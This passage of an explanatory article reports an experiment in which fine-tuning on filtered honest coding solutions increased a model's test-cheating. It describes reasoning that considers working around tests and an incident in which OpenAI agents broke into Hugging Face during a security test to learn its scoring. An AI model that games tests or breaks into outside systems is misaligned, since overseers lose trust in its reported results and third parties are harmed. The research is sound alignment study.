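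The researchers generated ten solutions to each problem under that prompt and kept only honest ones. They checked the results with another AI model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained the model on these solutions without the prompt, which had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than it had before training. When they left the prompt in during training, the model cheated less.

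The reasoning that came with the solutions probably explains this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered working around the test, then wrote correct code. Training on that example reinforces the thought of a workaround as well as the honest answer.

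The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. But in every model, training without the prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

Turner, who suggested the experiment, takes the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. The result also fits Byrnes's rule that the active thought gets the credit. But the researchers used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and tested only one kind of coding task. They didn't try training on the solutions without the reasoning, a follow-up that two commenters suggested. They think this process almost certainly isn't why leading models cheat today.

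The study shows that labelling every outcome correctly doesn't determine what a model learns to pursue. It leaves unclear whether the model learned to value passing tests or getting reward, because the original prompt also included a warning that the model wouldn't be rewarded if it failed the tests.

Evidence that AI agents can be interested in scoring itself comes from a security test in July 2026, during which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR later found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing the answers.

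Byrnes expects more of this as companies use more reinforcement learning. He thinks language models get both a rough human decency and human faults from imitating people, and that RLVR gradually dilutes the decency. Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which he says had no reinforcement learning, was badly misaligned, but he describes its craziness as very human. The problems he sees in newer models look more like the ruthless pursuit of a goal. He can't say how fast the dilution happens, but he believes reinforcement learning has contributed little so far, and if so, he considers it a bad sign that such problems are already obvious.
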